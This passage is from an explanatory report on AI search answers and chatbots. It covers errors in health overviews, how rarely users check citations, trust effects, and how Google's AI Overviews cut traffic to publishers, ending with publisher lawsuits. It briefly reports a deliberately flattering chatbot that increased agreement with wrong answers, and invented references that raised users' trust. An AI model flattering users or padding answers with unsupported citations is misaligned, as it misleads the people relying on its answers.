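Direct contradictions were rare, at about six pairs, but one concerned whether pregnant women can eat feta cheese. Feta can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause a miscarriage, so a wrong answer could be very serious. Mismatched figures were more common but are harder to interpret, because two reputable sources may give different ages for the same stage of a baby's development, and the audit did not determine which answer was correct. The 32.3% measures inconsistency, and the error rate of the overviews could be much lower.

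Someone who reads only the text that Google highlights will see more mismatches. In those passages, 40.7% of pairs were inconsistent, probably because the conditions that reconcile two answers are often in the surrounding sentences.

Hu and colleagues also looked for advice to consult a doctor or another health professional, and found it in 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets. They consider these shares too low, but acknowledge that no agreed standard exists for which questions need such a warning. Many parents' questions, such as when babies start to smile, don't need one, though a question about a medicine in pregnancy probably does. When the researchers reworded yes-or-no questions to ask whether something was safe or unsafe, explicit warnings became more common but still appeared in no more than about a fifth of the overviews.

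This finding can be reconciled with the 94.9% referral rate for emergencies. That rate covers only cases that doctors had judged to need urgent care, while the baby-care audit covers every question. The overviews may be fairly good at recognising an obvious emergency but still leave out a warning when the danger is less obvious, as with the feta.

Two other results are more favourable to Google. The first concerns leading questions, which had produced contradictory featured snippets about reptiles as pets. Hu and colleagues asked about each of 118 topics in neutral, positive and negative forms, such as whether juice is safe or unsafe for infants. The overviews showed no statistically significant tendency to agree with the wording, but the result was close to the usual threshold, so a modest tendency remains possible.

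The page code also contained 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. About 16% of these had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of the visible overviews, and they disagreed with the snippet more often. Many included anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material. Google's filter evidently caught some bad answers, although it let the contradictory advice on feta through.

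## Do people check the answers they are given?

Citations can expose a wrong answer only if readers open them, and readers rarely do. The best evidence comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) and a later paper on the same data, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues' *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). Pew, an American research organisation, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. When a search on Google produced an AI Overview, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits:

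| What people did next | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The remaining visits led to another Google search or to a site that was not among the links.

The 1% is approximate. Pew's software recorded the addresses people visited but not what Google had shown them, so the researchers repeated every search in April and compared the links with the address each person visited next. Some overviews had probably changed by then. They collected only the first three cited links, so they missed clicks on any others. On the other hand, if a page was both cited in the overview and listed in the results, they counted the click towards the overview. These problems could move the figure a little in either direction, but clicks on citations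 would still be rare.

A click is also an imperfect sign of a check. Some people open a source because they want to read more, and others check an overview by opening an ordinary result. But even if every click of either kind was a check, people checked on only about 9% of visits. The data can't prove that overviews make people click less, since overviews appear more often for long searches and for questions. However, Chapekis and colleagues found that people still clicked less when an overview appeared, even after allowing for the wording of the search and each person's habits.

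Google's results page matters most here because it accounted for 92% of AI search traffic in August 2025, according to Aral and colleagues. The little evidence on other engines is similar. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and judge whether the answers were accurate. On every system, the students hovered over references (which often brings up a preview) or clicked on them less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Twelve students are too few for a reliable estimate, but these students opened few sources even though their task was to judge accuracy.

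### What chat logs leave out

People can also check an answer by questioning the chatbot. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations. In 368,644 of them, users were replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, and in 28.7% of those replies they asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

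The chatbots often appealed to outside authority without linking to a source. Of the same 368,644 answers, 31.9% mentioned research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The real share of appeals to authority may be nearer 21%, because Biswas and Lin searched for set phrases and about a third of the matches they checked by hand were wrong. The 1.33% covers only addresses that survived in the saved text. Perplexity normally shows citations, yet only 0.5% of its saved answers contain an address, so users probably saw many links that are missing from the logs.

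The logs also don't show checks that people made elsewhere. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether vinegar is safe for a coffee machine, then opens the manufacturer's manual in another tab. If the manual confirms the answer and they move on to another question, the log records that they accepted the answer. If the manual contradicts the answer and they tell the chatbot, the log records a challenge but not the manual. If they close the chat, the exchange isn't counted, because Biswas and Lin left out answers that received no reply. The 28.7% therefore misses some real checks and includes some weak ones, since asking a chatbot "are you sure?" brings in no independent evidence.

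Browsing data can fill part of this gap. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, tracked 308 people in the United States and found that most chatbot use took place in sessions that also included a search engine. People had many chances to check the chatbot's answers through search, but this doesn't show that they did. The typical session with a search engine lasted almost two hours, so the search and the chatbot question may have been unrelated. When people switched between the two and did not switch back, 60% of the moves were from search to the chatbot, whereas someone checking a chatbot's answer would move from the chatbot to search.

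### Some people always check and others never do

To observe checking directly, researchers need to know which answers are wrong and which pages people open. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, three of which were deliberately wrong. Participants could follow the chatbot's links, press a button for a web search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

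Eighty-two of the 199 opened ordinary websites on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Checking was similarly concentrated in the conversation logs, where users in the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations questioned at least 70% of the answers they replied to. Few people therefore check at close to the average rate.

The chatbot's own links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. People who wanted to check an answer mostly ran their own search. Clicks on citations may therefore understate how much people check answers, though they are a fair measure of how much people use citations to check them.

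Participants were also no more likely to open other websites when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Trust mattered much more, and those who trusted chatbots more checked less. Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but those who opened more websites were not measurably so, perhaps because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web sources mislead. For example, one question asked which non-primate was the first to recognise itself in a mirror. The answer is the bottlenose dolphin, but many websites name the Asian elephant, which passed the test five years later. Checking probably works better on ordinary questions.

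Half of the participants used a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis, and the other half used a neutral one. Those with the warm chatbot agreed with wrong answers more often, but they did not check less. The effect on agreement is tentative, because it was one of many the researchers tested and the warm chatbot's users were not significantly less accurate overall. The sample may also be unusual, since most people dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension.

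### Citations raise trust whether or not they are real

People who don't open a citation may still take it as a sign that the answer is reliable. Li and Aral tested this on 4,927 people, a representative sample of US adults. Participants read text from real AI Overviews answering nine questions, such as whether more gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Some saw the text presented as an AI answer and others saw the same text presented as ordinary search results, so any difference in trust came from the presentation. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each response seemed, and said whether they would share it with a friend.

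On average, people trusted the text less when they thought AI had written it. This is the least secure of the main results, because it was the only one whose statistical significance changed when tested a second way. People who often used AI trusted the AI version more than people who rarely used it.

Li and Aral also tested several features that an engine might add to an AI answer:

| Feature | Effect on trust |
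|---|---|
| References with links | Raised it, whether the references were valid or not |
| Highlighting that marked how certain the AI was | Lowered it |
| Low ratings from other users, compared with high ones | Lowered it |
| Google's own explanation of how AI Overviews work | No effect on average |

Most importantly, invented or broken references raised trust about as much as valid ones. People in the group with references saw both kinds, each with different answers. They clicked more links and spent longer on the task than people who saw an AI answer without references. The references therefore led some people to look, but too few noticed the bad ones to reduce trust in those answers.

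It is reasonable to trust an answer more because it has references if references are usually good. But when people do this, an engine can gain trust by adding links of any quality and gets no advantage from adding better ones. References had a larger effect on people without a college degree. The rise in trust was clear for questions on inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for the other six topics, which included vaccines and climate change.

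One version of the highlighting marked only the passages the AI was unsure about, in orange. The other also marked confident passages, in green. Both lowered trust, and the orange-only version lowered it more. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but the design doesn't support this conclusion because nobody saw an answer with only green highlighting. The green may have raised trust and offset part of the effect of the orange.

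Lower trust is an improvement if the highlighted passages are more likely to be wrong, but the experiment did not measure whether highlighting helped people tell good passages from bad ones. The task was also artificial, because people rated answers to questions they had not asked.

### Effects on opinions

An unchecked summary can change what people think about a public issue. In Xu, Dash and colleagues' *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people in the United States looked at a mock results page about raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had the same mix of 12 results for its topic: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. One group saw only these results. The others also saw an AI summary of either the benefits or the harms, at the top or in the middle of the page. Everything in the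 summary was also in the results.

Participants then rated the product or practice on a six-point scale. Compared with the group that saw no summary, those who read about benefits rated it 0.38 points higher and those who read about harms rated it 0.40 points lower. These effects are small, about a quarter of the normal spread between people, but they came from a summary of about 100 words on the same page as the other side's arguments. Summaries at the top changed attitudes slightly more than those in the middle. Only the summaries of harms clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

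The results on the mock page were not clickable, so participants could not check the summary by opening them. The experiment shows how a summary affects someone who reads the page without opening any results, which describes most visits in Pew's data. It exaggerates the effect of an average overview, because Xu, Dash and colleagues deliberately made every summary one-sided. Many real overviews are more balanced, though Grossman and colleagues found that a third of those on debate questions opened by taking a side. Participants also answered right after reading, and their opinions may have moved back toward their earlier views later.

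### Effects on learning

Readers who rely on a summary may also learn less, even if everything in it is true. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People who learned about a topic from an AI summary risked gaining shallower knowledge than those who used web links, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun attribute this to summary readers not having to find and combine sources themselves.

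In one experiment, 1,501 evaluators read advice that participants had written after researching a topic with either AI answers or web search, without knowing which the writers had used. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that the evaluators found the advice based on AI answers less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. But PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that the writers' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and that people with something at stake might read an AI answer more carefully.

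Using AI and web search together may avoid the problem. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, used eye-tracking to follow 96 students who had AI, web search or both. The students with only AI finished fastest and trusted their tool most, but they looked at sources least. Those with both did best at applying what they had read to a similar task, and 78% of them tried to check one source against another. However, the researchers had told all three groups to verify their answers, so the experiment shows that people can combine AI with checking when told to, but not that they would do so unprompted. The students also kept their tools for the second task, so it doesn't show that those with both would remember more.

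These drawbacks matter only to readers who want to understand a subject. Someone who needs to know how often to descale a coffee machine loses little by not learning about limescale.

### The case for not checking

Checking takes time, and saving time is the main reason to use an answer engine. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) compared AI-based search with ordinary search in online experiments. According to Yazan and colleagues, people using AI-based search needed fewer searches to finish their tasks and were more satisfied, but on hard tasks they tended to accept the first answer even when it was wrong. In another experiment that Yazan and colleagues review, people who used ChatGPT visited fewer websites than people who used Google and made equally good choices.

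The benefit of summaries on a results page is less clear. In a field experiment described in ProMarket, a browser extension hid AI Overviews from some users. In a survey afterwards, users who had seen the overviews did not rate search quality or ease of finding information measurably higher. Frommholz (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, gave 30 people an academic search engine with and without AI summaries. The summaries had no statistically significant effect on workload or confidence, but a study of that size could easily miss a modest benefit.

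Most answers are also right. The Decoder reports 91% accuracy in Oumi's later tests, and at that rate a reader who checked every answer would find about ten correct ones for each error.

Most people didn't check ranked results thoroughly either. In Pew's data, people clicked on a result in only 15% of visits to pages without an overview. In Li and Aral's experiment, participants clicked less and spent less time when the text appeared as ordinary search results than as an AI answer. If people never read search results carefully, answer engines can't be the cause of their carelessness.

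This last argument is only partly convincing, because people who read only the extracts in a ranked list still saw the name of a website beside each one.

Checking can also mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which people who searched online to evaluate false or misleading news articles became 18–22% more likely to rate them as true.

### When a check is worth the time

Whether to check depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how much an error would cost and how long the check takes. If the check would catch every error, it pays when:

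chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of the check

At Oumi's error rate of 9%, a one-minute check pays if an error would cost more than 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11 minutes. Checks also miss errors, so the left side has to be multiplied by the share they catch. If they catch half, the error has to cost more than 1 ÷ (0.09 × 0.5), or about 22 minutes. The threshold changes a great deal with the error rate:

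| Chance that the answer is wrong | A one-minute check pays if an error costs more than | The same, if checks catch half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 minutes | 200 minutes |
| 9% (Oumi's obscure facts) | 11 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 20% (answers with significant accuracy problems in the EBU's news study) | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

Someone who is merely curious about the year a museum opened has no reason to check the answer, because a wrong year does no harm. But before traveling half an hour each way to visit, they should check the opening hours, since a wasted trip takes an hour. Financial losses can also be converted into time. If advice to use vinegar ruins a seal that costs £30 to replace, and the owner values an hour at £15, the error is equivalent to losing two hours. Checking the advice is then worthwhile if the error rate is 9%, but not if it is 1% and checks catch only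 half the errors.

A longer check can be worthwhile when health is at stake. In the September 2026 study of health overviews, 13% of the graded answers contained an error that doctors had named in advance. At that rate, a ten-minute call to a clinic saves time on average if a mistake would waste more than about 77 minutes, assuming the clinic would catch it. A wrong dose of a blood thinner could do far more harm than that. Opening the cited page is a poorer check, because the better-supported health answers were no more accurate than the others.

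Checking the cited page catches only some kinds of error. A reader who opened the page cited for the Goldsboro answer would have seen that the overview named the wrong river, but the page cited for the advice to eat rocks supported that advice. Checking can also make a reader less sure of a correct answer. About half of the overviews in Oumi's test were right but included an unsupported claim, and a reader might spend much longer than a minute checking that claim.

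The same arithmetic changes how we should interpret the experiment on chatbot warmth. Participants earned £12.50 an hour plus 10 pence for each right answer, so an error cost them about 29 seconds' pay. Because half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, even a perfect check was worth only about 14 seconds' pay on average. The 63 people who opened no websites made a sensible financial choice, though they may also have been careless. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer that a reasonable check would have exposed, and what counts as reasonable depends on the stakes.

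The calculation has two weaknesses as a defence of not checking. It counts only the consequences for the reader, who can harm other people by passing on a wrong answer. It also assumes that the reader knows how likely a particular answer is to be wrong. The 9% is an average for one set of questions, and the risk for a single answer may be close to zero or above 50%. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment could not tell which answers needed checking. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

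The engine often has information that the reader lacks, such as whether the pages it retrieved disagree or whether it found only one, which is a reason for it to tell readers when an answer is risky. It can also make checks faster. If a link opened at the exact sentence that supports a claim, a check might take ten seconds instead of a minute. At a 9% error rate, with checks catching half the errors, checking would then save time overall if an error would waste more than about four minutes, instead of 22.

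## Do written answers take visitors away from the sites they draw on?

Answer engines draw on websites, many of which need visitors. A visit can bring advertising income, a new subscriber or, on a forum, someone who joins the discussion. One hypothesis is that written answers replace visits, because a reader who already has the answer has no reason to open the page it came from. The other is that written answers lead people to sites they would otherwise have missed.

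Earlier services that displayed other people's work led readers to the sites it came from. Google News shows headlines and short extracts. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) cites a study of Spain, where overall news reading fell by roughly 20% after Google News closed there in December 2014. But an extract of a sentence or two usually leaves the reader wanting the article, whereas an AI Overview tries to answer the question in full.

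### Why before-and-after figures can't decide

Comparing a site's traffic before and after Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024 is hard to interpret because other things were changing too. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that visits to news sites had already dropped after early 2023, mostly because of a decline in direct visits, which don't come through search. Visits from search stayed fairly steady until May 2024 and then fell as well. The timing fits the launch of AI Overviews, but Google also updated its ranking system that August, and direct visits kept falling, which is hard to attribute to AI Overviews.

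Comparing searches with and without an overview has the same weakness as Pew's browsing data, because the two kinds of search differ in other ways too.

Marketing firms have published large estimates based on such comparisons, and PPC Land collects these estimates. Ahrefs put the loss of clicks for top-ranking pages at 34.5% in April 2025 and 58% in February 2026. Seer Interactive found that, for queries with overviews, the rate of organic clicks (clicks on outside websites that are not ads) fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025, while the rate of clicks on ads fell by 68%. An overview replaces the pages it summarises more directly than it replaces an ad, so something else was probably reducing clicks as well.

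### An experiment that hid the overviews

Agarwal and Sen avoided these problems by deciding at random who would see overviews. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome on a desktop computer. Each person installed a browser extension that recorded searches and clicks for two weeks. The extension treated three groups differently:

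- for 396 people, it left Google's results unchanged
- for 374, it removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap
- for 295, it sent every search to AI Mode

Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one, so they had little reason to behave differently because of the experiment.

The extension also recorded which searches would have produced an overview in the group that saw none. This let Agarwal and Sen compare the same kind of search in both groups. Of 70,132 searches, about 42% triggered an overview:

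| Searches | Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered an overview | Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Triggered an overview | Searches with no organic click | 72% | 54% |
| Triggered one at the top of the page | Organic clicks per search | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Triggered one lower down | Organic clicks per search | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Did not trigger an overview | Organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |

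When an overview appeared, it reduced organic clicks by 38% and made the search a third more likely to be "zero-click", meaning that the user visited no outside website. The small difference in the last row could be chance, which is expected because the extension didn't change those pages.

The count of organic clicks includes clicks on the overview's own citations, which made up about 8% of all clicks, according to Agarwal and Sen's ProMarket article. The 38% is therefore the loss that remains after counting the readers whom overviews sent to their sources.

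The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks, getting 0.12 per search below a top overview and 0.23 without one. Moving overviews down the page might not restore the clicks, because Google chooses the position and may place overviews lower for searches where people want to visit a website anyway.

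The number of searches, clicks on ads and people's satisfaction with search did not measurably change. Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June. PPC Land reports that in the new version, organic clicks fell by 39.8% and zero-click searches rose by 34.5%. The revision also breaks the result down by purpose. Overviews clearly reduced clicks in searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. For people looking for a particular site or trying to buy something, the estimates were too imprecise to show an effect.

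### What the experiment leaves open

Two weeks is a short time, and people may later learn to scroll past overviews or come to rely on them more. In Seufert's interview, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, the researchers said results were consistent when they swapped the two main groups after the first fortnight. Agarwal acknowledged that a survey at the end could miss small conveniences people had forgotten. The experiment did not cover phones and was too small to show which kinds of website lost most.

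The results for AI Mode are much less reliable. Participants in the AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the group that saw Google's usual pages. But many people in the AI Mode group removed the extension or installed another one to get around it. Those who stayed probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, so the groups were no longer comparable. Still, the AI Mode figure was low even though Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, which tends to raise the number of clicks per search. AI Mode probably does send fewer people to websites than an ordinary results page, though the experiment can't show by how much.

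### The effect across all searches

The 38% applies only to searches with an overview. To estimate the effect on all searches, we can combine the two kinds in proportion, holding searches without an overview at 0.63 clicks:

- with overviews: (0.42 × 0.38) + (0.58 × 0.63) = 0.525 clicks per search
- without overviews: (0.42 × 0.61) + (0.58 × 0.63) = 0.622 clicks per search

Overviews therefore reduce websites' organic clicks from Google by about 16%. Agarwal and Sen's averages for all searches fall by about 19%, from 0.64 clicks with overviews hidden to 0.52 with them shown. This fall is larger because people whose overviews were hidden also clicked slightly more on results pages that would not have had an overview anyway.

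The overall loss depends on how often overviews appear. If they appeared on 60% of searches and the effect on each stayed the same, the loss would be 22%. At the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues measured for trending searches, it would be 5%. A site that explains how to descale a coffee machine therefore has more to lose than one that people find by searching for a football team.

### Wikipedia lost visits from search

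*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studies a single website, Wikipedia, over a longer period. Wikipedia publishes data on how readers reach each article, and many articles exist in several languages. The October version of the paper compares visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, over 13 months from December 2023. During that time, Google launched overviews in the United States but not in Germany or France. If people everywhere had lost interest in Wikipedia, visits to all three editions should have fallen together.

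After the launch, visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French. For example, if German visits fell from 100 to 95 and English visits from 100 to 90, the relative fall would be 1 − 90/95, or about 5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month. Many readers who arrive from a search engine go on to other articles, so the loss of page views could be larger.

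The Wikipedia estimate is less secure than the experiment's because it assumes that the editions would have moved in parallel without overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that the result holds if other causes made the editions diverge after the launch by at most 40% of their largest divergence before it for German, or 35% for French. A larger divergence is quite possible and could account for the whole fall.

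The estimate also depends on the language used for comparison. Compared with Japanese articles, English ones lost 16.5%, though over a shorter period and with a very different readership. The February version of the paper counted all page views, used Japanese and three other languages for comparison, and found a fall of 15%. Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both cite that older figure. The newer one is better evidence about search because it counts only visits from search engines.

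A loss of 5% is consistent with the experiment. The comparable figure is the 16% fall for all searches, since the Wikipedia data include searches that showed no overview. Overviews also arrived later outside the United States, where many of English Wikipedia's readers live. If 40% of its search visits came from the United States, a 16% fall there would reduce the total by about 6%. Overviews were also newer in 2024, and Google was still adjusting when to show them.

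### Reddit gained comments

The best evidence for the discovery hypothesis comes from Reddit, a site made up of discussion communities. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in its ordinary results but does not let AI Overviews cite them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared 70,683 general communities with 34,329 adult ones between January 2024 and July 2025. After overviews spread beyond the United States in August 2024, daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of commenters rose by 12.4%.

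Zhang and colleagues explain this by the type of content. A summary can state which city is hosting the Olympics, so the reader doesn't need the source. It is a poorer substitute for a long discussion of what living in Paris is like, and may make people want to read the original. In line with this, communities built around opinions and personal experience gained about 18 comments a day, compared with 8 for factual ones. But discovery seems to have outweighed replacement even in the factual communities, since they gained comments too.

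Most of the gain disappeared after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025. By the paper's estimates, the effect on opinion and experience communities fell from about 17 extra comments a day to fewer than 5. People who can ask the search engine follow-up questions may have less need to ask them on Reddit.

These figures count comments rather than visits, so Reddit could have lost many silent readers and still gained comments from a smaller number of newcomers. Adult communities are also an unusual comparison group. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* points out that Google's ordinary results were sending Reddit more visitors in the same period. Zhang and colleagues found no jump in comments around Google's ranking update of March 2024 or its licensing deal with Reddit, but a gradual rise in the ranking of general communities could still look like an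 effect of overviews. The finding makes it plausible that some discussion sites benefit, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

### Google's claims about clicks

Google says that its AI features are good for websites. In August 2025 it claimed that total organic clicks were "relatively stable" compared with the year before, as Engadget reported in *Actually, AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*. Google's post, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025), accepts that some sites are losing traffic while others gain, and names forums, videos and first-hand accounts among those gaining. This fits the results for Wikipedia and Reddit fairly well.

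Total clicks can stay stable while overviews take clicks away, because the total is the number of searches multiplied by the clicks per search. To offset a 16% fall in clicks per search, searches would have to grow by about 18%. Reid testified that US searches had grown by 1.5% to 2% since overviews arrived, and in the experiment, overviews did not make people search more. If searches grew for other reasons, overviews would still have reduced the clicks websites gained from that growth.

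In July 2026 Google added that its AI features alone send "billions of clicks" to websites every week, while Search as a whole sends billions a day. Search Engine Journal notes that Google gave no baseline or method for either figure. The daily figure can't settle the dispute, because Google could truthfully report "billions" with or without overviews. Its five trillion searches a year come to about 14 billion a day, which at the click rates in the experiment would give about 7 billion clicks a day with overviews and 8.5 billion without them.

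Google also says that the remaining clicks are of higher quality, meaning that people don't quickly return to the results. The average click could improve in this way without any site gaining a reader, if overviews removed only the visits in which people glanced at a page and left. In their revised paper, Agarwal and Sen measured how often people went back to the results, how often they left within ten seconds, and how long they stayed, and found no meaningful difference between the groups. In the interview with Seufert, Sen acknowledged that Google might be measuring something they couldn't see, such as purchases.

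### What websites can now see

Until this year, website owners could not tell visits that came through Google's AI features apart from other search traffic. In June, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced reports that showed impressions, meaning how often links to a site appeared in those features. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google began adding clicks and the click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions) on 1 December. Owners see broad groups of queries instead of individual ones, which Google withholds for privacy reasons.

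When Google announced the change, it said that 50% of the sites that appear in its AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, checked a number of websites and found that most did not match the claim, though he warns that they are not a fair sample. Impressions in AI features had risen for all of them, but click-through rates had fallen for most.

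The reports can't show how many visits a site has lost. Suppose a page about limescale appears in 10,000 overviews and gets 100 clicks. The report will show a click-through rate of 1%, but the owner needs to know how many of the other 9,900 searches would have led to a visit without the overview. Finding that out requires a comparison with similar searches that had no overview. Google could run the experiment on a far larger scale than Agarwal and Sen did, and Agarwal assumes it already has.

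### Publishers' own figures

Publishers have reported much larger losses than 16%. These come from UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* and from Xu and colleagues' review of earlier reports:

| Reported loss | Reason for caution |
|---|---|
| Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025 | AI Overviews existed for only the last of the three years |
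| The travel blog The Planet D lost 90% of its traffic and closed | One extreme case, with no comparison site |
| The music site Stereogum lost 70% of its advertising revenue | The site's own explanation, and revenue also depends on advertisers |
| Members of Digital Content Next, a publishers' association, saw a median fall of 10% in visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier | A before-and-after comparison, though not limited to the worst cases |

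The last figure is the most informative, because it describes the typical publisher in a group. Twice as many members reported losses as gains. The experiment doesn't rule out much larger losses for individual sites, since an average loss of 16% can include sites that lost nearly everything and others that lost nothing. But a publisher can't tell from its own traffic figures how much of a loss came from overviews rather than from a lower ranking or less interest in its subject.

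Overviews do not cause all zero-click searches, which end without a click to an outside website. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that up to 68% of Google searches in the United States ended this way in early 2026. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 60% of searches ended without a click when Google showed overviews, compared with 50% when the extension hid them. People often search for things like the weather or the spelling of a word, and ordinary results pages already answered many of those queries.

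Sites that lose visits often lose advertising revenue too. Xu and colleagues found that at least 50.6% of the pages cited in overviews carried display advertising. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher earns roughly $9 to $31 from advertising for every thousand page views. A small site that lost 16% of 100,000 monthly visits would earn about $140 to $490 less a month, assuming one page view per visit. Several publishers have sued over losses they attribute to overviews.

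### Will there be less to draw on?

Answer engines draw on pages that people write partly because others visit them. If answers replace those visits, fewer people may write such pages, leaving the engines with less good material in the long term. This could harm both publishers and the people who use answer engines.

The strength of the loop varies with why people publish. In the coffee-machine example, the manufacturer would write its manual even if nobody found it through a search engine. The household-tips column may depend on advertising, which would put it at risk. The forum member wants to help and perhaps to be thanked, and neither happens if nobody visits the forum.

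For commercial publishers, the evidence is mostly individual cases. Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell, and Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026, citing the "decimation of search traffic". Both companies probably produce less as a result. These cases show that fewer visits can lead to less journalism, but not how much of the lost traffic is due to written answers, which are only one possible cause.

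Earlier research on Wikipedia suggests that volunteers contribute more when an article has a larger audience. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite it in support of the loop, but they did not measure whether editing declined along with visits. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, that found 25% fewer questions within six months of ChatGPT's release. That is a large fall, but ChatGPT then answered without linking to sources. Some of the missing questions may also have been ones the site had already answered, in which case little was lost.

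Reddit again seems to be an exception. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no decline in communities whose questions a language model could answer directly. It compared them with communities where people want support from other humans, and with a control group. But the informational and support communities were already diverging before ChatGPT existed, at rates close to the effects under study, so a modest decline could be hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues also found no clear change in new Reddit posts after overviews arrived.

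No study has measured whether AI Overviews reduce the amount or quality of what people publish. Any effect may take years to appear, because old pages stay online after their authors stop writing. A shortage would probably show first in subjects that need new reporting or testing, such as local news and reviews of new products, where old pages can't replace new ones.

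## What do publishers object to, and what have courts and regulators decided?

Publishers complain about more than lost visits. Suppose an answer engine uses a household-tips column to answer the question about descaling a coffee machine. The column's owner might object that the engine:

- copied the column without permission
- gave readers the advice, so that they had no reason to visit
- would stop only if the column also left ordinary search results
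- credited the advice to another site, or to nobody
- attributed advice to the column that it never gave

A payment would settle the objection to copying and might make up for the lost visits, but the engine could keep misquoting the column. These complaints also fall under different laws. Copyright law covers the copying. Publishers have mostly used competition law to challenge the loss of visits and their inability to refuse, and trademark law to challenge false attribution. It is harder to sue over missing credit, because US copyright law generally doesn't require someone who summarises an article to name its author.

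### Why Chegg and Penske sued Google

Chegg, an education technology company, and Penske Media, which publishes Variety, Rolling Stone and Billboard, both sued Google in 2025 under American competition law. Their central claim was that Google engaged in reciprocal dealing, which ThePrint describes as selling a product only to customers who sell or give the supplier another product in return. For example, a steel company might sell steel only to truck makers that supplied it with cheap trucks. The antitrust scholar John Mark Newman told CJR, a journalism magazine, that American enforcers had used the theory against conglomerates in the 1960s. He thought it had a chance of succeeding where other approaches had failed.

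Penske Media Corporation argues in its *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Amended Complaint* (2026) that publishers for years let Google copy their pages into its search index in return for visitors. Penske says Google itself recognised this arrangement as a "fundamental fair exchange". It says Google then began using the same pages to train its models, ground their answers, and republish the content on the results page. Publishers cannot block only these new uses, Penske argues, because one crawler collects pages for both search and AI.

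Penske could not block the crawler altogether without losing almost all of its visits from search, which come through Google. The same court had found in 2024 that Google held 89.2% of the market for general search. According to the brief, if search engines competed for publishers, none could demand free material for AI, and Google would have to pay for licences as other companies do. Penske therefore claimed that Google harmed it twice, by paying nothing for its articles and by using them to write answers that kept readers away.

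Penske also reported that by the end of 2024, its revenue from affiliate links (commissions on products readers buy) had fallen by more than a third from its peak (Tobitt, 2026, *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google*). AI Overviews had been a default feature for only about seven months by then, so other causes may account for much of the fall.

### Google's defence

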